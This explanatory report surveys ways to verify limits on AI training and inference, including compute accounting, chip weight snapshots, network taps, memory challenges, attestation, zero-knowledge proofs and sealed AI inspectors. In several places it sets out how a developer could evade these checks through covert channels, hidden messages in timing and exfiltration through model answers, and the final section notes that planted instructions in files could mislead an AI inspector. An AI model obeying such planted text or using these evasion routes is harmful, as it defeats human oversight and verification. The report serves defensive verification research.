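A second, undeclared run needs chips, and every hour they spend on it is unavailable for declared work. The auditor can therefore use compute accounting to put an upper limit on how much the developer could have hidden.

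Baker and colleagues think accounting works better for chips than for other ingredients of AI, because large AI projects need specialised chips that fill large buildings, while data and code take up almost no space. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that computing power is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it.

### Three ways to keep the account

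The auditor needs to know how much computing the chips did and how much of it the declared work accounts for. Neither figure is easy to get, because a chip's utilization, the share of its peak speed that goes into useful work, can be anywhere from under 1% to about 90%. Baker and colleagues set out three approaches:

| Approach | Total computing | Share that the declared work accounts for |
|---|---|---|
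| Assume efficient work | The hours in which chips were active | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × a high estimate of utilization) |
| Count operations | An estimate based on power use and other measurements | Declared operations × a low estimate of how many operations the chips perform for each one the model needs |
| Match physical signatures | The hours in which chips were active | The hours in which power use or data traffic looked the way the declared work should look |

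In each case, the auditor first has to confirm the declared work itself, for example by rerunning samples of it.

The first approach uses a high estimate of utilization so that a developer cannot gain hidden capacity by working more efficiently than it admits. Electricity meters on each server would show when its chips were active. Estimating the utilization the developer could have reached is difficult. Public and private data on similar projects give a rough estimate, and a detailed model of the work and hardware gives a better one.

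The second approach has to deal with repeated calculations. To save memory during training, chips often discard intermediate values and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart, who rate the feasibility of compute accounting as medium, give the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5×10^25. If the chips of this report's example developer repeated the whole first pass through the model, they would perform eight operations per weight and token instead of six, which would raise the total from 1.2×10^25 to 1.6×10^25. The extra 4×10^24 operations equal 20% of the cap in rule 1, and the auditor would have to establish that they were repeats. An agreement could ban repeated calculations, but training would become much less efficient. Inference normally has no such repeats, so this approach suits it better.

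In the third approach, the auditor runs the declared work on similar chips, records its pattern of power use, and looks for the same pattern in the developer's measurements. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might complete the declared work in fewer chip-hours while preserving the same power pattern, and nobody yet knows how practical that would be.

Data centres also run work unrelated to AI, such as weather models. The developer could move this work to other kinds of chips, or the auditor could inspect it directly if it isn't sensitive. Otherwise the parties need a separate way to verify it.

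### Ninety days in the example

Over 90 days, the example developer's chips provide 21.6 million chip-hours. At 40% utilization, the training run of 1.2×10^25 operations takes 8.3 million chip-hours, which keeps all 10,000 chips busy for almost 35 days. The developer then serves 200 billion tokens a day for just over 55 days. At two operations per weight for each token, serving takes 4.42×10^24 operations. Chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. If their utilization is only 10%, serving takes 12.3 million chip-hours.

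About a million chip-hours, 4.5% of the total, remain unaccounted for. They may have gone to repairs and restarts, and meters could confirm that the chips were idle. If the chips were active, the developer could have trained another model with 1.4×10^24 operations, 7% of the cap. It could instead have served about 880 billion tokens from an unregistered model, which would break rule 3.

These results depend on the assumed utilization. Baker and colleagues note that developers commonly reach about 50% utilization in training. The example's inference plan also listed only 5,000 chips, which would have to run at about 19% of their peak speed to handle 200 billion tokens a day.

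| Utilization | Training, million chip-hours | Serving, million chip-hours | Unexplained | Training that would fit in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 40%, serving 10% | 8.3 | 12.3 | 4.5% | 7% of the cap |
| Training 50%, serving 10% | 6.7 | 12.3 | 12% | 24% of the cap |
| Training 40%, serving 19% | 8.3 | 6.6 | 31% | 48% of the cap |
| Training 50%, serving 19% | 6.7 | 6.6 | 38% | 75% of the cap |

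An auditor therefore needs a range of error to interpret a reported gap of 4.5%. In this example, the auditor can rule out a second run as large as the cap, but can't rule out a run half that size. The auditor also has to add up the gaps across periods. If 12% of capacity stayed unexplained for a year, the developer could use that capacity for a run of nearly 2×10^25 operations.

Assuming high utilization is unfair to an honest developer whose code is slow. If its training ran at 40% and the auditor assumed 50%, the developer could not account for 1.7 million chip-hours that it had used as declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help the developer work more efficiently, although rival states may be reluctant to share the necessary techniques. Cankaya proposes reducing the error with exact reruns, which reveal the batch size, the software and the layout of the chips.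 From these, the auditor can work out how long the declared work should have taken.

No matter how precise accounting becomes, it cannot catch violations of rule 2, because fine-tuning on the banned texts takes only about 17 chip-hours. Cankaya also doubts that totals would be enough for an agreement between rival states, because they show little about which models ran or what people used them for.

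A domestic regulator can get some of the figures from companies that rent out chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that these companies calculate each large customer's computing from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilization and the time they were active. A customer could stay below the reporting limit by splitting its work among several companies, so the companies would have to share information. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, points out that the developer and the chip owner may be the same company. It also reports that estimates based on hardware and on model size can differ by a factor of two even when nobody is cheating. For the example run, that is the difference between 60% and 120% of the cap.

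Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for decades. They take the material at a plant at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. For this reason, inspectors also rely on seals and cameras. Inspectors can weigh plutonium again a year later, but nobody can go back and measure what a chip did, so an AI agreement needs instruments that are already running when the work takes place.

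### Snapshots from the chips

Chips could supply evidence of what they ran. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that each chip's firmware (its built-in software) save a copy of the weights held in its memory. It would do this at random moments, about once every ten days, so that the developer could not swap in different weights beforehand. The developer would store the copy, and the firmware would keep the copy's hash where only the firmware could change it.

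A large model is spread over many chips, so each snapshot contains only a fragment of the weights. A fragment is still enough to identify a training run, because an unrelated run is extremely unlikely to produce the same one. The developer has to provide a transcript that reproduces the fragment, and if it cannot, the auditor has evidence of an undeclared run.

The auditor picks some chips at random and inspects them. The inspector can go to the data centre, or the developer can remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site. For each chip, the inspector

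1. checks the serial number, which shows that this is the right chip and that the developer still has it;
2. reads the stored hashes and compares them with those of the declared training runs;
3. looks for signs that someone has tampered with the chip or its firmware.

The physical inspection matters because most attacks on a chip's electronic protections damage it in ways that are very hard to hide.

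Shavit adapts the sampling formula to work out how many chips the auditor has to inspect in a year:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − x × (1 − e^(−30f)))

Here, p is the chance of detection the auditor wants, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day, and x is the share of the developer's yearly capacity that the hidden run would use, assuming the chips work at peak speed. The last bracket is the chance that a chip took at least one snapshot in the 30 days before the inspection, which is 95% if f is 0.1.

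A hidden run of 2×10^25 operations would take up 6.3% of the example developer's yearly capacity. The auditor would need to inspect about 37 of the 10,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from that run. For a run the size of the smallest gap in the account, 1.4×10^24 operations, the same chance would require about 540 inspections. Snapshots can therefore reveal some of the hidden training that accounting is too imprecise to rule out.

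Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to check 232,000 of 10 million chips a year to detect a training run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Detecting one the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model, among 100,000 chips would take 24,300 inspections a year.

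Nobody has yet built this system. In 2025, Erben and colleagues said the necessary technology was not available. Chipmakers would have to write the firmware and block any version without the logging function. A state might suspect that a rival's chipmaker had left a way to bypass the logging. Shavit adds that firmware cannot yet reliably distinguish AI training from other scientific work, so some chips would need exemptions. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer agreed to have monitored.

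### Hashing everything that enters and leaves

To catch a developer that drops exchanges from the log before committing to it, the auditor needs a record of the traffic that the developer cannot edit. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device called a network tap to produce one:

1. The device sits on every link between the data centre and the outside world, and hashes all the data that passes through.
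2. It sends the auditor only the hashes, and the developer keeps the data.
3. The developer declares what each stretch of traffic was, such as an answer to a user or a file download.
4. The auditor later picks some hashes, and the developer supplies the matching data for examination in a secure facility.

If that data contains an exchange that is not in the inference log, the log is incomplete.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Simple glass splitters copy the light in the optical fibre, so the developer receives the same data as the auditor and can recalculate the hashes. The device also overwrites unused fields in the data packets and sends the packets on a fixed schedule, to keep anyone from hiding messages in the fields or the timing.

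In the example, the traffic would take more space to store than the log, because services that send an answer one token at a time wrap each token in about 200 bytes of formatting. At 100 billion answer tokens a day, that makes 20 terabytes of traffic a day, compared with 0.8 terabytes for the text of the log. Storing a year of traffic at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $146,000 a month, less than a third of the cost of renting the 10,000 chips for one day.

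A tap at the boundary does not reveal what happened inside, so a developer could train a hidden model without any unusual traffic as long as the results stayed in the building. Cankaya and colleagues therefore aim to stop useful results from getting out. The largest remaining leak is information hidden in the model's own answers. They estimate that in the worst case, with 200,000 chips serving at full speed, this leak could carry a one-terabyte model out in under three days. Exact reruns of the answers could close most of it.

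A developer could also fake breakdowns to send signals, but a cluster of that size could send only about a thousand bits a day this way, and an auditor can monitor the failure rate. Meta had one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, the example developer should have about five a day, and would need to explain fifty.

Taps inside the data centre could provide evidence of the computation itself, but what they capture depends on where they are placed. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an inner tap captures traffic at its own level and traffic on its way to higher levels, but can miss exchanges lower down, such as those between chips in the same rack. Inference is easier to enclose with taps than training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model on their own. During training, chips across the cluster exchange gradients,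 so the auditor has to put one boundary around the whole cluster or tap some very fast internal links.

Taps are already common in other industries. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. But as of June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had not yet tested their design on real hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The design also assumes that no data leaves by another route. Ensuring this requires guards, cameras and sensors to check for hidden transmitters.

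### Filling the memory

A hidden model has to be stored somewhere. In a memory challenge, the auditor tests whether a machine has any room for it. Amodo's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with one version, in which the developer fills all of a machine's memory with numbers that the auditor can predict. The auditor then asks for the numbers at random locations and sets a short time limit. If the machine returns the right numbers in time, every time, it almost certainly has no room for anything else.

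The machine generates the numbers itself from a seed, because sending them over the network would take hours. Each number is the hash of its own position and some earlier numbers. A cheater who had kept a model in memory would have to calculate a long chain of hashes to recover a missing number. In Amodo's set-up, the processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, but recovering a number would take at least 65,536 hashes.

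Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and overwrote more than 1,900 of 2,000 megabytes of memory, along with a connected disk. After further tests with Nvidia's H200 chips, it estimated that overwriting the working memory of one GB200 server would take 43 minutes. Overwriting the server's disks could take more than 24 hours, because a drive writes much more slowly once its fast cache is full. The program needs a small part of the memory to run, so that part can't be overwritten. Amodo aims to keep it below one gigabyte.

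A developer could avoid losing a hidden model by moving it to another machine, so the auditor has to wipe every connected machine at once or cut the links between them. Afterwards, anything new has to come in through the monitored network, and a hidden run has to start over. Suppose the example developer used the 4.5% gap for hidden training at a steady pace. If the auditor wiped the machines every 30 days, no single run could exceed about 2.4% of the cap. A 43-minute wipe would use 0.1% of the month. Wiping the disks too would use more than 3%, or at least $480,000 of chip time.

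A memory challenge can also test whether a machine holds the data the developer says it does, because fetching the data from another server takes slightly longer. According to Cankaya, nobody has yet shown that a device on the network can measure this difference reliably enough to tell one server's memory from another's.

### Power meters and other sensors

An electricity meter shows when a chip is working, but converting energy into operations is harder. Baker and colleagues express the total as

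operations = ∫ P(t) × E(t) dt

P is the power in watts, and E is the number of operations the chip performs per joule. If a chip draws 700 watts while performing 4×10^14 operations a second, E is about 5.7×10^11. But E changes with the number format, the temperature and how much data moves to and from memory. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the time of day alone changed the speed by 1–2%. The auditor may get one total if the chips were training and another if they were serving users, and would need other evidence to decide between them.

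Power meters on individual chips would give more precise results than a single meter for the building, which also measures the power used for cooling, but the auditor would need thousands of them. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. To prevent spying through the meters, inspectors could read them on site while the owner watched.

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test such measurements on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid aims to estimate the amount of computing from power use to within 10%. For the example's declared work over 90 days, a 10% error would be 1.6×10^24 operations, or 8% of the cap. The institute will organise attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid says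 the system is not strong enough for a treaty and that nobody knows how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

Chips also produce telemetry, which is data on their own power use, temperature and memory activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier that uses this data to recognise training even when it is disguised. On servers with several chips, it correctly classified 98–100% of types of work it had not seen before. On single chips, it missed an average of 6.2% of disguised training. It did worst on a form of adapter training by evaders who had access to an earlier version of the classifier, catching less than half. This is a serious weakness for rule 2, because fine-tuning a model on banned texts with an adapter takes little compute.

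The classifier also depends on telemetry, which a developer that controls the machines might falsify. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether an auditor without trusted telemetry could infer how busy a chip is from measurements of its speed and memory.

### People who know

Large AI projects involve hundreds of employees, any of whom could tell an auditor about a violation. Baker and colleagues list who would be likely to know:

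| Violation | People who might know about it |
|---|---|
| False records of declared work | The project's researchers and engineers; the officials or managers who ordered it; anyone who worked on deceiving the auditor |
| Undeclared work in a known data centre | The same groups, and the staff who manage the cluster |
| An undeclared data centre | The same groups, and builders, maintenance workers, guards, suppliers of chips and electricity, and finance, purchasing and legal staff |

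Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. In the United States, whistleblower tips contributed to roughly $2 billion in fines by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023, and the agency pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result. An EU directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

A state could watch its researchers or block their messages, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement require relevant staff to regularly visit a nearby building that the auditor controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the developer could not tell who had spoken up. To protect trade secrets, the parties would agree in advance on what employees may disclose.

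Employees can also help an auditor find omissions even if they don't know about a violation. In an interview, the auditor can show an engineer the declarations about their work and ask whether those declarations are accurate. If the engineer remembers using 2,000 chips in a month when the records show them idle, the auditor has a reason to investigate.

A hidden run is more likely to be reported if more people know about it. Suppose each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be 87% with 200 people but 18% with 20. These figures assume that people decide independently. A developer could make the chance much lower by picking loyal staff and telling each of them very little. Rewards can also attract false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose paying a reward only when other evidence confirms the claim.

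Internal correspondence can reveal what people would not volunteer. A hidden run on a thousand chips for a month would probably leave behind chip bookings, budget requests, fault reports and complaints from teams that had to wait. The auditor can search for project names that appear in none of the declared plans, then check whether the dates of those messages match gaps in the account. The EU's AI Act lets regulators request documents from companies. But a state is unlikely to open its officials' messages to a rival, so the rival would have to rely more on interviews and its own intelligence agencies.

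### Chips that nobody declared

The account covers only the machines the auditor knows about. If the example developer had another 1,000 chips in an unmarked warehouse, the total could be wrong even if every meter and tap in its main data centre were accurate. At 40% utilization, those chips would reach the cap in rule 1 in about 19 months.

Shavit's plan includes tracking each chip from the factory to its owner, which is feasible because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would then ask to see chips with randomly chosen serial numbers to check whether any had disappeared. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, and governments may never locate some of them. Several owners could also pool small numbers of chips for one training run, so an international auditor would have to treat all their chips as a single stock.

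Regulators can look for large clusters through chip sales, companies' announcements, energy use and satellite images. They could also require owners to report them, as the United States did in a 2023 executive order that it has since revoked. That rule applied to clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations a second. The example developer's 10,000 chips reach only 10^19, so the developer would not have had to report them.

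Erben and colleagues suggest another clue, based on scaling laws. If a model performs much better on tests than its declared training should allow, some of the training may have happened elsewhere. Better algorithms or distillation could have the same effect, so the auditor would still have to find any undeclared chips.

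## How can records be checked without revealing their secrets?

The records that prove the most are also the most damaging for a developer to disclose. An auditor who holds the weights can rerun any logged exchange, but could also keep a copy of a model that cost about $17 million to train. The data and code in a training transcript would help a competitor build a similar model, and inference logs contain users' private conversations. A hash reveals almost nothing, but an auditor who has only hashes cannot test any of the three rules. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some international agreements.

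The parties have four ways to check the records without revealing their secrets. They can examine the records on a cluster they both trust, on hardware that protects a program from the machine's owner, or on two separate computers whose results they compare. They can also replace the examination with a mathematical proof.

### A cluster that both sides have inspected

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that combines simple monitoring devices in every data centre with one separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can process records in confidence. They think that serious work could make such a scheme possible within a few years. For the example developer, an examination could go like this:

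1. Inspectors from both sides check the chips, cables and software before the cluster goes into use.
2. They remove every connection to the outside except one narrow channel that both sides can watch.
3. The developer brings in the records that the auditor has picked, and the cluster compares them with the earlier commitments.
4. The cluster runs the agreed tests and releases only a short result, such as a pass or a fail.
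5. Both sides watch while staff wipe the memory and disks.

The cluster can run almost any test that an auditor holding the records could run. The reruns and memorization tests for the example's transcript would take 1,000 chips about 12 days and cost roughly $550,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Several developers could share the cluster, which would cost about $17.5 million a year to rent.

The cluster's location is harder to settle than its price. The government that controls the building could seize the weights inside, and putting the cluster in a neutral country would require the developer to send its most valuable records abroad. Cankaya would rule this out for rival states and would not let confidential data leave the developer's own facility, even in encrypted form.

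Both sides also have to trust the chips. Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon. The layout stayed the same, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. If the parties bought ordinary chips and picked them at random, neither could easily tamper with the ones they picked, but a government might have influenced the manufacturer. A company and its national regulator could probably accept that risk. Cankaya advises researchers working on agreements between rival states to stop trying to build complex chips that both sides can trust.

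### Confidential computing

A processor with confidential computing keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read them. The records can then stay in the developer's building, but the auditor needs evidence of which program is examining them. A procedure called remote attestation provides it:

1. At the factory, the chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
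2. The developer loads the agreed checking program into the protected part of the machine, and the hardware hashes the contents of that memory.
3. The program creates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
4. The auditor sends a random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old statement.
5. The hardware signs the hash, the program's public key and the random number together.
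6. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's public key, and compares the hash with that of the program both parties have read.
7. The auditor uses the program's public key to set up an encrypted connection to it.

The developer can make the same checks before it releases any records. AI companies have a similar use for attestation in their own services. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it as a way to protect both weights and users' data. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a scheme in June 2025 in which a security chip hashes every stage of a machine's start-up, and a separate server releases the decryption keys only if the hashes match the expected values. Anthropic called the scheme an early sketch.

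The known weakness is that an owner with physical access to a chip might extract its signing key and use it to sign false statements about what the chip was running. As noze points out, the chip maker Nvidia says the protection on its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. The auditor therefore risks receiving a false statement if the machine is in the developer's building, while the developer risks having its records exposed if the machine is in the auditor's. Guards and cameras from both sides reduce the danger, but security then depends partly on the guards.

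Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation makes everyone dependent on the chip vendor's keys and firmware and works only on certain chips. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist pressure from foreign governments or from their own. But for companies under domestic rules, attestation is the most practical of the four methods today, because the hardware is already on sale and can run a test as a program, without anyone turning it into equations.

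### Two examinations, one answer

Inspectors who must confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead face a similar problem, because the owner cannot let them see the design. Researchers have tried using a device called an information barrier, which measures the radiation from the container and shows only yes or no. The owner worries that the device secretly stores the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it would approve a decoy. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A review that Cankaya quotes found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

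Cankaya's design therefore does without a shared trusted computer. Each party brings its own to a sealed room in the developer's data centre, and the room releases nothing until both computers give the same answer:

1. The auditor sends in the hashes it wants to check, over an optical link that carries light in only one direction.
2. The developer gives both computers the matching data and the details they need for an exact rerun.
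3. Each computer compares the data with the hashes, reruns the declared computation and tests whether it complied with the rules.
4. The computers compare their results. If the results differ, nothing leaves the room and the parties investigate.
5. If the results agree, both parties receive them. When nothing is wrong, the message might contain only the hashes that the auditor sent in.

If the auditor programmed its computer to send out pieces of the weights, the developer's computer would not produce the same message, so the comparison would block the message. If the developer programmed its computer to approve everything, the auditor's computer would still find the violation. Each party has to trust only its own machine and some optical parts that are simple enough for both to inspect. For example, they can check the glass splitters that copy the signal under a microscope.

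An approved message could still carry hidden information in its timing or in small changes to the light. The developer therefore passes it through a gateway, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back, then sends the message on in batches or at random times. A splitter returns a copy to the auditor's computer, which checks that the gateway hasn't changed the message. The auditor's computer could also leak one bit by falsely reporting a change, so the parties would agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate.

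The comparison works only if both computers repeat the original work exactly. The AI chips that do the reruns are too complex for even their owner to secure fully, so Cankaya proposes that a much simpler device control them and do the hashing and comparing.

Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the example developer, 1% would buy 100 chips, or 50 for each party. One of those chips could rerun 3,000 logged exchanges in under an hour. But the transcript checks that take 1,000 chips 12 days would take 50 chips nearly eight months, and both parties would have to run them. A 1% budget is therefore enough for sampling logs but probably not for checking a large training run promptly.

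The design is a working draft that Cankaya published to invite criticism, and nobody has yet tested the whole system. Most of its parts are ordinary products, so Cankaya hopes that parties could install it within months. It is probably the best fit of the four for rival states in the near term, if both sides accept permanent guards and inspections.

### What a zero-knowledge proof shows

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove a claim about a record without showing the record to anyone outside. The developer commits to its weights and later proves a statement such as "the weights behind this commitment, given this prompt, produce this answer". Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and they learn nothing else about the weights.

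Checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers. Suppose a developer states that table A times table B equals table C. The auditor can pick a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

For example:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22     r = 1
    3 4         7 8         43 50         2
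```

B × r is 17 and 23. Multiplying A by that column gives 63 and 143, which matches C × r. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last number in C × r would be 145 and the check would fail. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion to recompute C. A wrong table can pass by luck, but the chance is tiny if the numbers in r are picked at random from a large enough range.

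Modern proof systems extend such tests to a whole computation and use commitments so that the auditor never sees the tables. The developer usually derives the random numbers by hashing what it has already committed to, which prevents it from choosing convenient ones. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the developer also mixes in random values that hide the weights and intermediate results.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies zero-knowledge proofs to evaluations. A developer can prove that its model achieved a certain score on a test without revealing the model's weights, and a regulator could put that proof in the model registry under rule 3.

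Song describes a proof of inference as evidence that the provider possesses a computation that fits the rules. The proof does not show which chips ran the computation or when. To check whether the data centre sent the proved answer to a user, an auditor needs to compare the answer with hashes of the outgoing traffic.

### The cost of proving inference

In 2024, the system zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the same system at 388 seconds on a model with 7 billion weights. Two systems from late 2026 are much faster.

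FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic released it in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, a sparse model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion for each token (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) handles longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would reveal the weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

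| System | Model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 183 kilobytes | 2.4 seconds |
| FlashProve | 400 billion weights, 17 billion used per token | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens on one H100 | 19 megabytes | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| *Sable* | 32 billion weights | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on one chip | 141 megabytes | 19 seconds on one processor core |

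Proving still takes far more computation than running the model. FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much chip time as an ordinary serving program takes to read the same text, and *Sable* takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving program.

If proving time grows with the number of weights used per token, FlashProve would prove about 9 tokens a second on one chip for the example's 200-billion-weight model. Proving all 200 billion daily tokens would take about 250,000 chips, 25 times as many as the developer owns. A random sample of 3,000 exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would take about 90 chip-hours and cost $180. FlashProve's preparation takes 39 minutes for Maverick and covers roughly 16 million requests. One preparation would last the developer two hours if it proved every exchange, or more than 14 years if it proved 3,000 a day.

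The arithmetic is a bigger obstacle than the price, because these systems prove calculations with whole numbers, while AI services normally use floating point. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of the 192 ordinary replies Anthropic tested matched the top choice of FlashProve's whole-number model at every position. A developer who wanted to prove its logged answers would therefore have to serve the whole-number model. Solberg built a program that does this. It generated text about as fast as a common 8-bit version for a single request, and at 79% of that version's speed for 32 requests at once. The whole-number model lost some accuracy, with its most likely next token matching the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

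FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens, does not cover answers that involve random sampling and does not hide the model's architecture, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports. The time it takes to produce a proof might also leak information about the weights. The researchers verified the protocol's mathematics by computer, but not the software that creates the proofs or the fast program that checks them. Anthropic has nevertheless suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

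Song avoids the whole-number model by proving that randomly selected pieces of the original floating-point computation are each correct to within a rounding limit. As with log entries, proving more pieces raises the chance of catching a provider that cheats. But a provider that derives the selection from a hash can retry in private until the selection misses its errors. By default, Song therefore proves 105 pieces of each of three kinds, or 315 in total, so that a provider with half of its computation wrong has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of success even after 2^64 attempts. If an auditor supplies the random seed after the commitment, 153 pieces are enough for a looser guarantee of one in a million.

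The default settings would let a provider skip just under half the computation, or replace just under half the tokens. Lowering both limits to 10% would make proving take about 6.6 times as much work. Such limits may be good enough for customers who suspect they are getting a cheaper model, but they are too loose for a treaty, because a forbidden answer may need only a few altered tokens. Song also hasn't yet shown that the newest version of the system is fully zero-knowledge.

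### Can anyone prove a training run?

Training is much harder to prove because each step depends on all the steps before it. Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds to prove one pass of a 512-token text through a finished model with 13 billion weights, but their proof does not cover the model's training. Another system, VeriLoRA, can prove one step of adapter training on a model of the same size in about 250 seconds. At that speed, proving 500,000 steps would take about four years on one chip, and the example's steps are far larger.

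*ZkAudit*, one of the systems in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), is designed to let auditors check a training run while its data and weights stay hidden. The developer commits to the data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask for the result of any calculation on the committed data or weights. Under rule 2, that calculation could be a search of the whole dataset for banned texts, which would find a small collection that random sampling would miss. But proving the result of a search over 10 trillion tokens would itself take an enormous amount of computation.

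Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive. For the example run, that would be more than $8 trillion. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that a different design could bring the developer's extra cost down to 2–10%:

1. The developer commits to the model's design, the data and the starting weights.
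2. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between machines.
3. The auditor picks a step and some random entries from one of its tables.
4. The developer reruns the step and proves that those entries match the earlier hashes and follow from the declared calculation, down to the floating-point rounding.

Most of the saving comes from checking a small sample instead of the whole run. With a sample of 4,605 entries, the auditor would almost certainly find an error that affected 1% of a table. If only one entry in 10,000 were wrong, the same sample would miss it 63% of the time. Like other kinds of sampling, the design would probably miss a single step with banned texts. The design suits rule 1 better, because each proof can include a running total of operations and show that the total is under the cap.

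The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to, since proving a sample of a frontier run's operations may be feasible even though proving all of them is impractical. But Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues made their estimate without building the system. They expect a working prototype to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which calculates the gradients. They write that nobody has done this for a model of even a million weights, and that a fundamental obstacle would force them to rethink the protocol. VeriLoRA, which they cite, has proved a backward pass through a much larger model, though only for adapter training and with whole-number arithmetic.

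Their design also leaves out sparse models, reinforcement learning, training across several data centres and traffic between chips in the same server. Many leading models are sparse and go through reinforcement learning, so the first working version would probably not cover a typical frontier model from start to finish. An agreement signed soon should not depend on such proofs, although it could allow the parties to adopt them later. Cankaya, for example, would replace the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs if they mature.

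### Who reads the records?

Some questions about the records require judgement, such as whether a piece of code has a hidden purpose or whether a conversation about viruses was legitimate research. A human expert can answer them but cannot forget what they have read, so an engineer who spends a week with a rival's training code will remember its best ideas.

The developer can ask for assessors it has approved who agree not to work for a competitor for some years. Cankaya suggests inspection teams include people with different backgrounds who watch one another. People are also slow, whereas Cankaya expects a verification system to screen millions of pieces of work a day.

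The parties can delete an AI inspector after it has read the records. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) puts a language model in protected hardware, where it can list, search and read the developer's files. The auditor asks questions from outside and receives only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error" in reply to each. A filter blocks everything else, including the model's reasons.

One choice among four carries at most two bits of information, so the most that 40 questions can reveal is

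40 × log2(4) = 80 bits

At that rate, extracting the example's 400 gigabytes of weights would take 40 billion sessions. However, four sessions could in principle reveal a 32-byte cryptographic key, and a single question could reveal whether a secret project exists. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total number of sessions and a chance to object to questions unrelated to the rules.

Rowstron tested the inspector on the code behind 21 published computer science papers. When given the wrong paper, the inspector correctly answered in all 21 cases that the code neither implemented the paper nor produced its results. It also answered three more subjective questions, such as whether the code was of production quality, and 18 of those 63 answers changed between the two rounds of tests, although the code was the same. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes.

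These tests did not use real protected hardware. The files went to an outside company's model because smaller models that could run locally were less capable, but a developer could not share its secrets this way in a real audit. A developer could also plant instructions in its files to mislead the inspector. Rowstron's system cannot prevent this, but it fixes the hashes of all files beforehand and has both sides sign a record of what the inspector read, so any planted text remains as evidence.

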